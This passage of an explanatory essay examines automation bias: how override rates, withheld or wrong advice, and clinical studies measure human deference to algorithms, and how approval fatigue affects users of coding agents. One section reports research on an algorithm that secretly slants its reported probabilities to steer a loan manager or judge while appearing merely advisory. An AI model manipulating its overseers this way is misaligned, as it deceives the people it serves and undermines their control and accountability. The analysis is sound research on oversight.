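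Now add a third caseworker, Pieter, who never opens the file. He copies the screen except on 18% of claims, picked at random, where he does the opposite so as to look conscientious. Pieter's override rate is 18% and his score is 0.68, exactly the same as Henk's. No statistic that uses only recommendations and decisions can separate them. (One that also used the correct answers could, since Pieter would be wrong more often.)

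The same problem affects the factory experiment. Based on its figures, an accurate student who covered up the accurate system's light would have scored about 77%, not 100%, so that group's average of 60% is closer to complete independence than it looks.

Very low override rates are easier to interpret. Clerks in Poland's job centres overrode their program in fewer than 1 case in 100. It is hard to believe they were judging independently, because two people sorting the same jobseekers would rarely agree that often. To interpret more ordinary rates, an auditor needs to know what the operator would have decided without the advice.

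### Asking for a decision first

The simplest test is to have the caseworker record one decision before seeing the recommendation and a final one after. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results into four outcomes. If the first decision was right and the advice wrong, keeping the decision is correct self-reliance and changing it is over-reliance. If the first decision was wrong and the advice right, changing it is correct AI reliance and keeping it is incorrect self-reliance. Reliance can't be inferred when the first decision already matches the advice. For Henk, that would leave only 18% of claims as evidence.

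Researchers have not agreed on what to call these outcomes or how to score them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews three competing views and finds little research on whether they hold across fields. If someone starts out wrong and then takes correct advice, this counts as "appropriate reliance" under one view and "beneficial over-reliance" under another.

For quantities, the weight of advice divides how far the person moved from their first estimate by how far the advice was from that estimate. If a shop manager meant to order 60 units, the software recommends 100 and the manager orders 90, the weight is 30/40, or 0.75. This is the $\alpha$ of the earlier delegation formula, but calculated from behaviour instead of set as a policy, and with the manager's first estimate in place of the reference process.

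Recording people's decisions before they see an algorithm's advice often shows that the advice changes their decisions less than their final agreement with it would suggest. *Man and machine* (2026), in a review of AI in the courts, cites a 2019 laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

The method changes the influence it is meant to measure, though. Marijke would have to read the file, which she does not normally do, and people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. An office that normally shows the recommendation first could therefore find much less influence in the test than the recommendation has in daily work.

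### Withholding the advice

A second method hides the recommendation in randomly chosen cases and otherwise leaves the operator's routine unchanged. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyse such a trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between releasing the arrested person on a signature alone and requiring cash bail. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment, combined with a fixed formula, produced a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it only in a random subset.

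When the judge saw the recommendation, the decision matched it in 716 of 948 cases, or 75.5%. When the judge did not see it, the decision still matched what the system would have recommended in 659 of 943 cases, or 69.9%. The difference is 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so it is probably real but small. Most of the agreement would have happened anyway, so the 75.5% figure alone makes the judge look more deferential than the comparison suggests.

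The 5.6 points are a net figure. If the recommendation pushed some decisions towards it and others away, the two effects would partly cancel, and more decisions would have changed than the figure shows. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found possible signs of similar cancelling in preliminary data from the first randomised trial of the same assessment. They found little overall effect on the judge's decisions, but there were hints that the scores led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom the system rated as risky.

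Randomly withholding advice would expose Pieter at once, since he would have nothing to copy and would have to start reading files. The method is less reliable with someone who has used the system for years. A judge who has seen a thousand scores may have learned roughly how the formula works and keep applying it when the score is hidden. Comparing decisions made with and without the score would then understate the system's influence.

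### Showing the wrong advice

The harshest test is to give advice that is known to be wrong and see who follows it. Doing this deliberately to real families would be indefensible, but it happened by accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the county's child welfare hotline, where call workers decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, the workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20. The system labelled investigation mandatory in the highest-risk cases, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

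The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had sometimes seen a different score from the one the model should have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones shown. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

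This result alone would also fit a hotline staffed entirely by people like Henk, because someone who ignores the score will disagree more with bad scores than with good ones. But De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that screening decisions changed markedly once the tool was in use, which would not happen if everyone ignored it. Together, the findings suggest that workers used the score and often noticed when it was wrong, which they could do because they also had the call itself and the county's records. However, most of the errors were mild and the glitch did not occur at random, so this evidence is weaker than a planned experiment would give.

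The city could run a cleaner version on old claims for which it already knows the right answer. For each claim, a coin toss would determine whether the screen showed "approve" or "refuse". The test result is then

$$P(\text{refuses} \mid \text{screen shows "refuse"}) - P(\text{refuses} \mid \text{screen shows "approve"}).$$

Marijke gets 1, Pieter 0.64, Henk about 0 and the contrarian −1. Douer and Meyer's score would also work properly on these claims, and would correctly give Henk 1, because a coin toss has no connection with the facts. The weakness of the test is that caseworkers who realise they are taking it will probably read more carefully than usual.

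### Influence and reliance in four medical studies

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed four studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. They used the first diagnoses to compare how often clinicians agreed with the AI and how much it had influenced them. They report a total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, although their figures for the individual studies add up to 314 clinicians.

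Their influence index is the doctor's final agreement with the AI minus the doctor's initial agreement, with both figures corrected for chance agreement. Their separate measure of "appropriate reliance" is the share of cases in which the doctor responded well to the advice, for instance by taking it when it was right or resisting it when it was wrong.

| Study | Clinicians | Final agreement with the AI | Answers changed | Influence index | Appropriate reliance |
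|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 8% | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 72% | 24% | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 6% | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The last two rows matter most. Final agreement with the AI was practically the same for X-rays and MRI scans, so a hospital that tracked only agreement would wrongly conclude that the doctors used both systems in the same way. The orthopaedists who read the X-rays started out agreeing with the AI on about 58% of images and moved towards it. The radiologists who read the MRI scans agreed with it on about 71% of scans before they saw its answer, and their few changes went away from it about as often as towards it. When the radiologists' first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, their odds of keeping their own answer were about seven times their odds of switching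 to the right one.

The X-ray study also shows why influence and reliance need separate measures. It had the highest influence index but lower appropriate reliance than the endoscopy and ECG studies. This is possible because the index counts every move towards the AI, even when the AI was wrong.

None of these numbers is very precise. In the X-ray study, seven orthopaedists read 12 X-rays each, making 84 decisions, and changed about 20 of them. For the MRI study, the breakdown by type of doctor and type of advice gives small positive values, from 0.03 to 0.18, which are hard to reconcile with an overall figure of zero, so "very little influence" is a safer reading than "none". When a doctor is already right and the AI agrees, the appropriate reliance measure counts the case as a success only if the doctor's confidence then goes up, which is impossible for a radiologist who was completely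 certain from the start.

The index also has a ceiling that depends on how often the person and the software initially disagree. If Marijke read the files first and agreed with the software on 82% of claims, then dropped her own view every time they differed, her index would be only about 0.36. An index of 0.27 can therefore reflect a lot of deference.

### An adviser whose number nobody copies

All of this assumes that an adviser controls decisions by getting people to follow its recommendations. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) describes an algorithm that steers a person to its target decision even though the person never adopts the number it recommends.

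In their example, a loan manager sees an estimate of the chance that an applicant will repay. Like many people, the manager treats high probabilities as lower than they are. When the screen shows a probability $n$, the manager acts as if it were

$$g(n) = \frac{n^{0.5}}{n^{0.5} + (1-n)^{0.5}}.$$

The rule is easier to follow in odds, because it takes their square root. If the algorithm reports a chance of 0.80, which is odds of 4 to 1, the manager acts on odds of 2 to 1, a chance of about 0.67. That is more cautious than the bank wants. An algorithm that has learned this rule can report 0.94 instead, which is odds of about 16 to 1. The square root of 16 is 4, so the manager then acts on a chance of 0.80, as the bank wants.

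The algorithm can learn the rule from the manager's past decisions, including those made while it was still reporting its actual estimates. Cases where two applicants looked identical to the manager but received different estimates are helpful, since any difference between the decisions must come from the estimates. The algorithm can also offset favouritism. In Xu and Dean's example, a judge is more lenient to women, so the algorithm reports 0.27 for a woman and 0.64 for a man to get the same decision of 0.4 for both.

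Control on this scale requires strong assumptions. The manager has no private information about the applicant, follows a fixed rule without random variation, and does not suspect anything. The algorithm knows the right decision exactly and knows which of the applicant's features the manager takes into account. The right decision must also lie within the range the manager is willing to consider. If the manager never treats anyone's chance as better than 0.7, no number the algorithm reports will bring the manager to 0.8. Xu and Dean present the result as a best-case limit. Real managers would be harder to steer because they learn things from meeting applicants and their judgment varies from day to day.

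A manager who notices the slant, and whose goals differ from the bank's, can correct for it. The algorithm then has to slant its numbers further, and the manager has to correct more. Xu and Dean show that if both adapt to each other at once, exact numbers stop being useful, and the algorithm can convey only a range that contains the true figure. In the worst case, it gives the same recommendation for everybody, so the manager learns nothing from it.

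Until then, the manager's record suggests independent judgment. Nearly every decision counts as an override if an override is any decision that differs from the number on the screen. The bank could point to that record if anyone complained, even though its own preferences determined the result. Xu and Dean call this arrangement "accountability laundering". Randomly withholding the number would reveal its influence, because the manager would decide differently without it. An auditor would have to compare the reported numbers with what borrowers later did to detect the slant. Only about 80% of the applicants whom the algorithm rated at 0.94 would have repaid.

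## How operators come to accept every recommendation

In her first weeks with the software, Marijke probably checked every recommendation by reading the file as she always had and comparing her own conclusion with the software's. The two would nearly always have matched. If the software was right about 98 claims in every 100 and a proper check took ten minutes, she would have spent 500 minutes, more than a full working day, for each mistake she found, even if she recognised every one.

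One busy afternoon Marijke skips the file on a claim that looks simple, and nothing happens, as she should expect when 49 out of 50 recommendations are right. When a recommendation is wrong, the office usually finds out only if the claimant appeals. If one wrong decision in ten leads to an appeal, she can skip about 500 files before a complaint arrives, and by then she may not remember the claim. She is even less likely to hear about a wrong approval, because claimants don't appeal when they receive money they shouldn't have.

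An operator learns from experience that she can safely skip checking the software's recommendations, and on most days this is true. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. Her attention moves to the telephone and the queue at the desk, where things go wrong if she looks away. A year later, the software recommends refusing a family that qualifies, and she confirms the recommendation because it looks like all the others.

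### Wrong advice and missing advice

Automation bias like Marijke's leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice. Marijke refuses a claim because the software recommends it, although a payslip in the file shows that the family qualifies. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the system did not flag it. If the software is supposed to warn her about duplicate claims but misses one, she pays the claim twice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, in which the operator has stopped watching.

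The classic experiment on both is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same study. Eighty students flew a very simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

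The eight flights included 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no instruction on six and gave a wrong one on another six. Skitka's team told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. Afterwards, all the students with the aid remembered that the instruments were always right.

| Type of event | Number | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
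|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gives the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid says nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gives a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is what remains after subtracting the other two rows from the total.)

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the gap between the two groups should cause alarm about cockpit design.

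The bottom row is less alarming, because the students with the aid did better overall than those without it. They gained more on the 88 ordinary events than they lost on the other twelve. A student who obeyed every instruction, and did nothing when the aid gave none, would have scored 88. The students with the aid scored 88.7, so their own judgement added less than one event in a hundred. They could have scored 100 by reading the instruments, but a student who blindly obeyed the aid would still have outscored the average student without one.

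An office may fail to notice automation bias partly because total errors can go down when it introduces good software, even if everybody stops checking the output. Nobody is looking for the errors that remain, which are the ones the software makes.

### Trust, shortcuts and attention

Skitka's results don't fit very well with the most common explanation, which is that operators trust the machine too much. On that explanation, Marijke doesn't check the software because she thinks it is better than it is. But Skitka's students underrated their aid. On average, they guessed that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. They also knew that the instruments were more reliable, and still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions.

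Differences in trust between students did matter. The more often students thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors of commission they made, with a correlation of −0.44. (The report's text gives the opposite relationship, but its table of correlations shows this one.) Errors of commission correlated more strongly, at 0.66, with the feeling that the aid let the student off-load responsibility. However, the students answered these questions after flying, so some may have based their answers on how much they had relied on the aid.

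Another explanation is a mental shortcut. People avoid effort when they can, and copying an answer that is usually right takes less effort than working one out. On this view, Marijke may know accurately how often the software is wrong and still use its recommendation in place of the file because it is good enough. The shortcut should then become more tempting as checking gets harder, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more when it is difficult to confirm an output independently. But in the simulator, a check took only a glance at another part of the same screen.

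The third explanation is divided attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Operators then shift attention to the manual tasks. The aid's long record of success makes this shift seem harmless, which encourages a bigger one next time. Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias, which earlier researchers had studied separately, as overlapping results of this process.

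Their account explains why people who know better still fail to check, but one result of the simulator study does not fit it well. If the aid had freed the students' attention for the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it did not improve significantly. The students with the aid also reported the same difficulty and effort as the others. Perhaps the tracking scores varied too much to show a small gain, or the students withdrew attention from the gauges without putting it to use elsewhere.

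An operator can accept wrong advice in three ways, each of which fits a different explanation. Marijke may never open the file, which fits a shortcut. She may open it and look over the payslip without taking in the figure, which looks like a failure of attention. Or she may read the figure, notice that it contradicts the advice on the screen, and conclude that she must have misunderstood the rule. Too much trust would predict this last case, the only one in which she weighs the evidence and sides with the software. The office's records contain the same entry in all three cases.

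Adding a second person does not necessarily help. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students flew alone and 48 pairs flew together, with both members responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students who flew alone. People often make less effort when they share a task, and each member of a pair was already sharing it with the aid. Adding the word "verify" to every instruction from the aid had no effect either. Students who had learned about automation bias beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after the usual training), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

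### Doctors who received wrong advice

The students were not pilots, but professional pilots also followed a false automated warning. In a simulator study in the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots a false warning with an instruction to shut down an engine. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would not shut down an engine on such a warning alone, and would reduce its power to idle instead.

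Medicine has better evidence on how much experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

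| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still got most of those scans wrong. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right.

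A radiologist who, like Marijke, copied all 40 suggestions would have got 28 right. At the rates in the table, an inexperienced radiologist would get about 25, a moderately experienced one about 26 and a very experienced one between 28 and 29. The two less experienced groups would therefore have done better by copying everything. They rejected some correct suggestions and accepted most of the wrong ones, so they had as much trouble telling good advice from bad as they did with accepting too much.

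The study is good evidence that a suggestion can lead a trained reader to a wrong answer, since the same people read scans with right and wrong suggestions. It is weaker evidence of how much harm this would do in a hospital. A hospital would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong on 12 scans in 40. A real system would make fewer errors and so mislead radiologists on fewer scans, but they might also be less alert to the errors it did make.

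Later researchers studied language models, which add fluent reasons to their answers. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of doctors diagnosing written cases with ChatGPT-4o. All the doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. The published account, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, explains that some doctors received recommendations containing errors, while the control group received error-free ones.

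According to the medical newsletter AI-Rx, the control group scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy and the group with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower, with a gap of 18.3 points for the doctors' first choice of diagnosis. The newsletter wrongly attributes the loss to AI exposure, since both groups had AI. The trial shows that trained doctors diagnose less accurately with bad advice than with good advice, even when they are free to ignore it. It doesn't show whether they would have done better without AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), the same researchers randomised 72 trained doctors, who saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, to test whether a nudge would make them check more carefully.

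The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review reports that correct advice multiplied the probability of a right decision by ten, but this presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% can't increase tenfold. It also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong AI outputs more often.

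Expertise gives some protection in reading scans and making diagnoses, but the pilots show that this protection can be slight. In *Automation complacency*, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that experts are no better protected than amateurs, because complacency is partly a learned habit. The mammography results contradict this as a general claim. It is more plausible for routine work, where experts have had years to learn that checking rarely finds an error, than for an experiment that lasts an afternoon, which is too short for anyone to acquire the habit.

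Doctors may also be unaware of how much they rely on AI. Janhonen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which automation bias played a part in nearly half of the errors that clinicians made with AI assistance. In interviews, all of the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. Douer and Meyer's students knew fairly well how much they were relying on a red or green light, but their task was much simpler.

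Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who used PreA from those of doctors who worked without it. If doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments, the two sets of notes should have differed. The paper calls this compelling evidence against direct adoption, which is too strong, because the test would miss a doctor who copied a correct assessment that any colleague would also have written. But the result does suggest that PreA did not change doctors' decisions much.

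### When disagreeing costs more than agreeing

An operator can also pay full attention, know exactly how reliable the software is, and still accept too many recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) show how this can happen in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, using a model in which a mistake hurts the operator more if they made it against advice.

In the benefits office, the model works as follows. A caseworker reads the file, sees the recommendation, and puts the probability that the claim fails the conditions at $p$. Refusing a family that qualifies has a cost $c_I$, and approving one that does not has a cost $c_{II}$. A caseworker who cares only about these costs compares the expected loss from approving, $p\,c_{II}$, with the expected loss from refusing, $(1-p)\,c_I$, and approves if

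$$p \le \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}.$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. Now suppose that the screen says "refuse". If the caseworker approves anyway and turns out to be wrong, there is an extra personal cost, $\Delta_{II}$, such as an unpleasant talk with the supervisor. The caseworker then approves only if

$$p \le \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_{II}}.$$

With all three costs equal to 1, the threshold falls from one half to one third. A caseworker who sees a 40% chance that the claim fails would have approved it at the old threshold, but now refuses it. The 40% already includes the information in the recommendation, so the prospect of blame changed the decision.

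McLaughlin and Spiess also include a matching penalty, $\Delta_I$, for wrongly refusing a claim that the software recommended approving. The two penalties can differ. If auditors look for money wrongly paid out and nobody looks for families wrongly turned away, $\Delta_{II}$ is large and $\Delta_I$ is close to zero. Caseworkers will then follow "refuse" recommendations too often, but when the software recommends approval, they will judge the claim more or less on its merits.

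Even a modest penalty can reverse every decision if the caseworker has no time to read the claims. In the office from the first table, where 5% of claims fail the conditions, the software recommends refusing 135 people and is right about 40 of them. A caseworker who knows those figures, but nothing about the individual claims, should put $p$ at about 0.30. If both mistakes are equally bad, the best policy is to approve all 135. Once the penalty for a wrong override exceeds about 1.4 times the harm of an ordinary mistake, the caseworker refuses all 135, including the 95 who qualify.

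The penalty in this model applies only to overrides that turn out to be wrong, so a caseworker who is certain will still override. Many offices instead require a written justification for every override and none for an acceptance. This adds a fixed cost, $k$, whether the override is right or wrong. The condition for approving against advice becomes

$$p \le \frac{c_I - k}{c_I + c_{II}}.$$

If $k$ is larger than $c_I$, the right-hand side is negative and the caseworker never overrides a refusal, even when certain that it is wrong. Even a decent caseworker with 30 claims left at five o'clock may mind a half-hour form more than a wrongful refusal that the family can appeal.

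McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why operators may feel pressure to follow a recommendation. One is institutional, since overriding a recommendation can trigger an audit or a backlash. The other is psychological, since people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and they measure both from a reference point. If the recommendation supplies that point, a bad result after ignoring it feels like a loss the operator caused. The model can't establish how strong these pressures are in any real office, but McLaughlin and Spiess cite research by Albright on bail decisions, which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks. They suggest that the algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation, so that the operator has no advice to go against.

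Targets can have the same effect as blame. Janhonen and colleagues point out that a vendor may sell a program as decision support while busy clinicians use it for "decision substitution", because their employers expect them to see more patients. They argue that if nobody could assess the factors behind a recommendation in the time available for a patient, the result is substitution, whatever the vendor calls it. A hospital that sets its schedule by how fast the software works therefore limits how much its doctors can check.

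### Job centres, insurers and coding agents

Clerks in Poland's job centres, who hardly ever overrode the profiling program, faced several of these pressures at once. In the model, the fear of supervisors that AlgorithmWatch describes is a $\Delta$, and the rules that made it hard to change a person's category are a $k$. The same program in effect made the decisions in some areas but not in others. Psychology alone would not explain that difference, and local management and workload are more likely causes. Poland abandoned the profiling in 2019.

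The best-known case in American health insurance is PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna. It compares the test or treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, who can refuse payment. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) obtained internal documents for ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

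Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment. Even if both claims are true, a doctor can't read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, and a patient who has had a test still has to pay for it if the insurer won't. Patients in California sued in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case and let others proceed.

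The dispute over UnitedHealth's program nH Predict is about targets set for staff. The program estimates how many days an older patient will need in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Ross and Herman reported for the medical news site STAT in 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's estimate. An employee with that target has little reason to ask whether a patient needs another week. Janhonen and colleagues give an example of information a program may lack: a patient who can't yet walk on level ground may live in a building with no lift.

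Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their complaint alleges that patients win over 90% of appeals against these refusals, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, almost no wrong refusal ever came back to the employee who issued it, which is how Marijke learned to stop checking. The figures don't show that 90% of all refusals were wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth says that the program is a guide for families and care providers and doesn't make coverage decisions, and that the lawsuit has no merit. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims and allowed the other two, for breach of contract and breach of good faith, to continue.

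Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. In *Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests. It said that constant clicking leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% approval rate alone does not prove this, just as Henk's agreement with the software did not prove deference. If 93% of requests are harmless, a careful user will approve 93% of them. To tell fatigue from good judgement, Anthropic would need to know how often users approve requests they should refuse. Anthropic's reaction is still some evidence of fatigue, because "auto mode" lets a second AI system answer many of the requests for the user.

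Another Anthropic report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), shows that users let Claude Code act without asking more often as they gain experience, from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among those who had used it for around 750 sessions. On the 1978 scale of automation, users who do this move the software from level 5, where it waits for approval, to level 7, where it acts and then informs the person.

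So far, the experienced users look like Marijke. But they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Many had apparently stopped approving each step in advance and instead watched the work and stepped in when it went wrong. This may be a better use of attention than approving every step, although an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted the wrong file. The comparison is also between different groups of people, and anyone who disliked how the agent worked had probably quit long before session 750.

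## What is left of the human role when advice is always followed

Suppose Marijke, the caseworker who accepts every recommendation, refuses a family that qualifies for benefits. The letter has her name at the bottom, so the father rings her to ask why. She can read him the reason on her screen, but she can't tell him what she made of his payslips, because she never opened the file.

Many people would call Marijke a cog in a machine. Step by step, the complaint goes like this:

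1. The software has produced its recommendation before Marijke takes up the claim, and she will approve it whatever it is.
2. The result of her step is therefore fixed before she takes it, and a rubber stamp would do the job as well.
3. It is unfair to make people answer for results that they had no hand in fixing.
4. Marijke has to answer for the refusal, so the arrangement is unfair to her.

The weak point is the phrase "will approve", which covers two different situations. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) describes a clerk at a vehicle registration office who turns a driver away for having proof of insurance on a phone instead of on paper. The clerk may sympathise, but the job is designed without the power to make an exception. Marijke has that power but habitually doesn't use it, and because her habit helps determine the result, she can't say that she had no hand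 in it. How far she is to blame for the habit is less clear, since long queues, strict targets and tedious override forms could produce it in almost anybody.

The complaint also combines four kinds of harm. Marijke stops using her judgement and may lose the skill to use it. She may take the blame for other people's mistakes. The family doesn't get the human decision that the city promised. Any of these can happen without the others. If the city guaranteed never to blame Marijke, her skills would fade just as fast and the family would still have no money.

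### Approval in a few seconds

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) calls a system quasi-automated if it is automatic in all but name and includes a person only as a rubber stamp. In each of his three cases, the person has very little time.

One example is the driver of a partly self-driving car. According to research Wagner cites, drivers need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to control the car adequately. Few emergencies on the road last that long.

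At borders, algorithms use airline booking records and social media data to estimate which passengers may be criminals, and police officers decide whom to search. Wagner thinks an officer is very unlikely to ignore a lead from the system. One reason is that each search also tests the algorithm, so the police learn something even if the passenger is innocent.

The last example is the contract worker who moderated Facebook posts, with a few seconds to judge each one. Algorithms chose which posts these workers saw, partly by counting users' complaints, and another algorithm checked their decisions for consistency.

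The border case has the weakest evidence. Wagner bases his claim about officers on conversations with people who know the system. He also cites the average of 12 seconds that an EU border guard takes to judge whether any traveller is legitimate, but this doesn't measure how long guards spend assessing an algorithm's output.

Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation. The operator may have little time, poor qualifications for the task, heavy legal liability or little support with demanding work. The operator may also have to adapt to the system instead of the other way round, or lack relevant information. The last sign is that the operator has no authority to change the decision, or hardly ever uses it.

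Marijke has training, a complete file and full authority, so she would pass most of these tests. She fails the last one because she never disagrees. But how often someone disagrees is a poor test by itself, since Pieter would pass it by reversing recommendations at random. Heavy liability by itself is also weak evidence that someone is a rubber stamp, since surgeons carry it and aren't considered rubber stamps. It becomes suspicious when the person who carries it has little time or power.

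### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who work with automated systems to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator may take the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the system and whoever built it.

One of Elish's examples is the Uber crash of 2018. When Elish wrote, the safety driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter. The driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023. If she was looking at a phone, as investigators alleged, she deserved some of the blame, but other people had built the software that warned her far too late.

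Elish's fullest example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that this account left out the designers of the control room, the managers who had cut corners on testing valves, and the regulators who had let them.

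Unlike Marijke, these operators overrode the automatic safety system. Elish quotes a journalist who thought the plant would have saved itself if they had left the pumps alone. The nearest person can therefore be blamed whether they overrode the system or followed it.

Sometimes people blame the algorithm instead. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about tools that score a defendant's risk. Many did not think the tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their own risk. Marijke may benefit in the same way. As long as nobody in the city checks refusals, "I followed the recommendation" is a strong defence. The family then has nobody to hold responsible, which is a different problem from blaming the wrong person.

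Wagner looks to aviation for a fairer way to divide responsibility. EU rules on reporting incidents call for a "just culture", in which front-line staff are not punished for actions that fit their experience and training, but can be punished for gross negligence. That would protect a border guard who had 12 seconds, but it might not protect Marijke, who had access to the file all year.

### Judgement and deference

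Whether Marijke is negligent depends on whether she looks at the evidence against the system's advice. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, which they regard as negligence, operators follow the system without looking at available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, which they call epistemic deference, operators look at that evidence and follow the system anyway, treating its judgement as more credible simply because it comes from the system.

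Their example is a radiologist who sees a lump in a patient's lung. The lump has irregular, spiky edges and the patient has smoked for years, both well-known warning signs. The software classifies the lump as benign. The radiologist believes it probably isn't, but assumes the software knows better and sends the patient home without a follow-up.

On one philosophical view, acting autonomously means acting in line with one's own beliefs, so a radiologist who follows the software against their own judgment is not acting autonomously. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this argument fails if the radiologist was unsure and trusted the software more. They then appeal to the capacity to revise one's beliefs. A doctor who keeps giving up right answers for the software's wrong ones, and never trusts it any less, is no longer using that capacity properly. They also argue that an organisation can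 weaken people's sense that they are entitled to decide, for instance by demanding a long justification for every override.

Deference can also be good judgement. Suppose that a caseworker who reads the files is right about 90% of claims, the software is right about 98%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the software is

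$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.10}{0.98 \times 0.10 + 0.02 \times 0.90} \approx 0.84.$$
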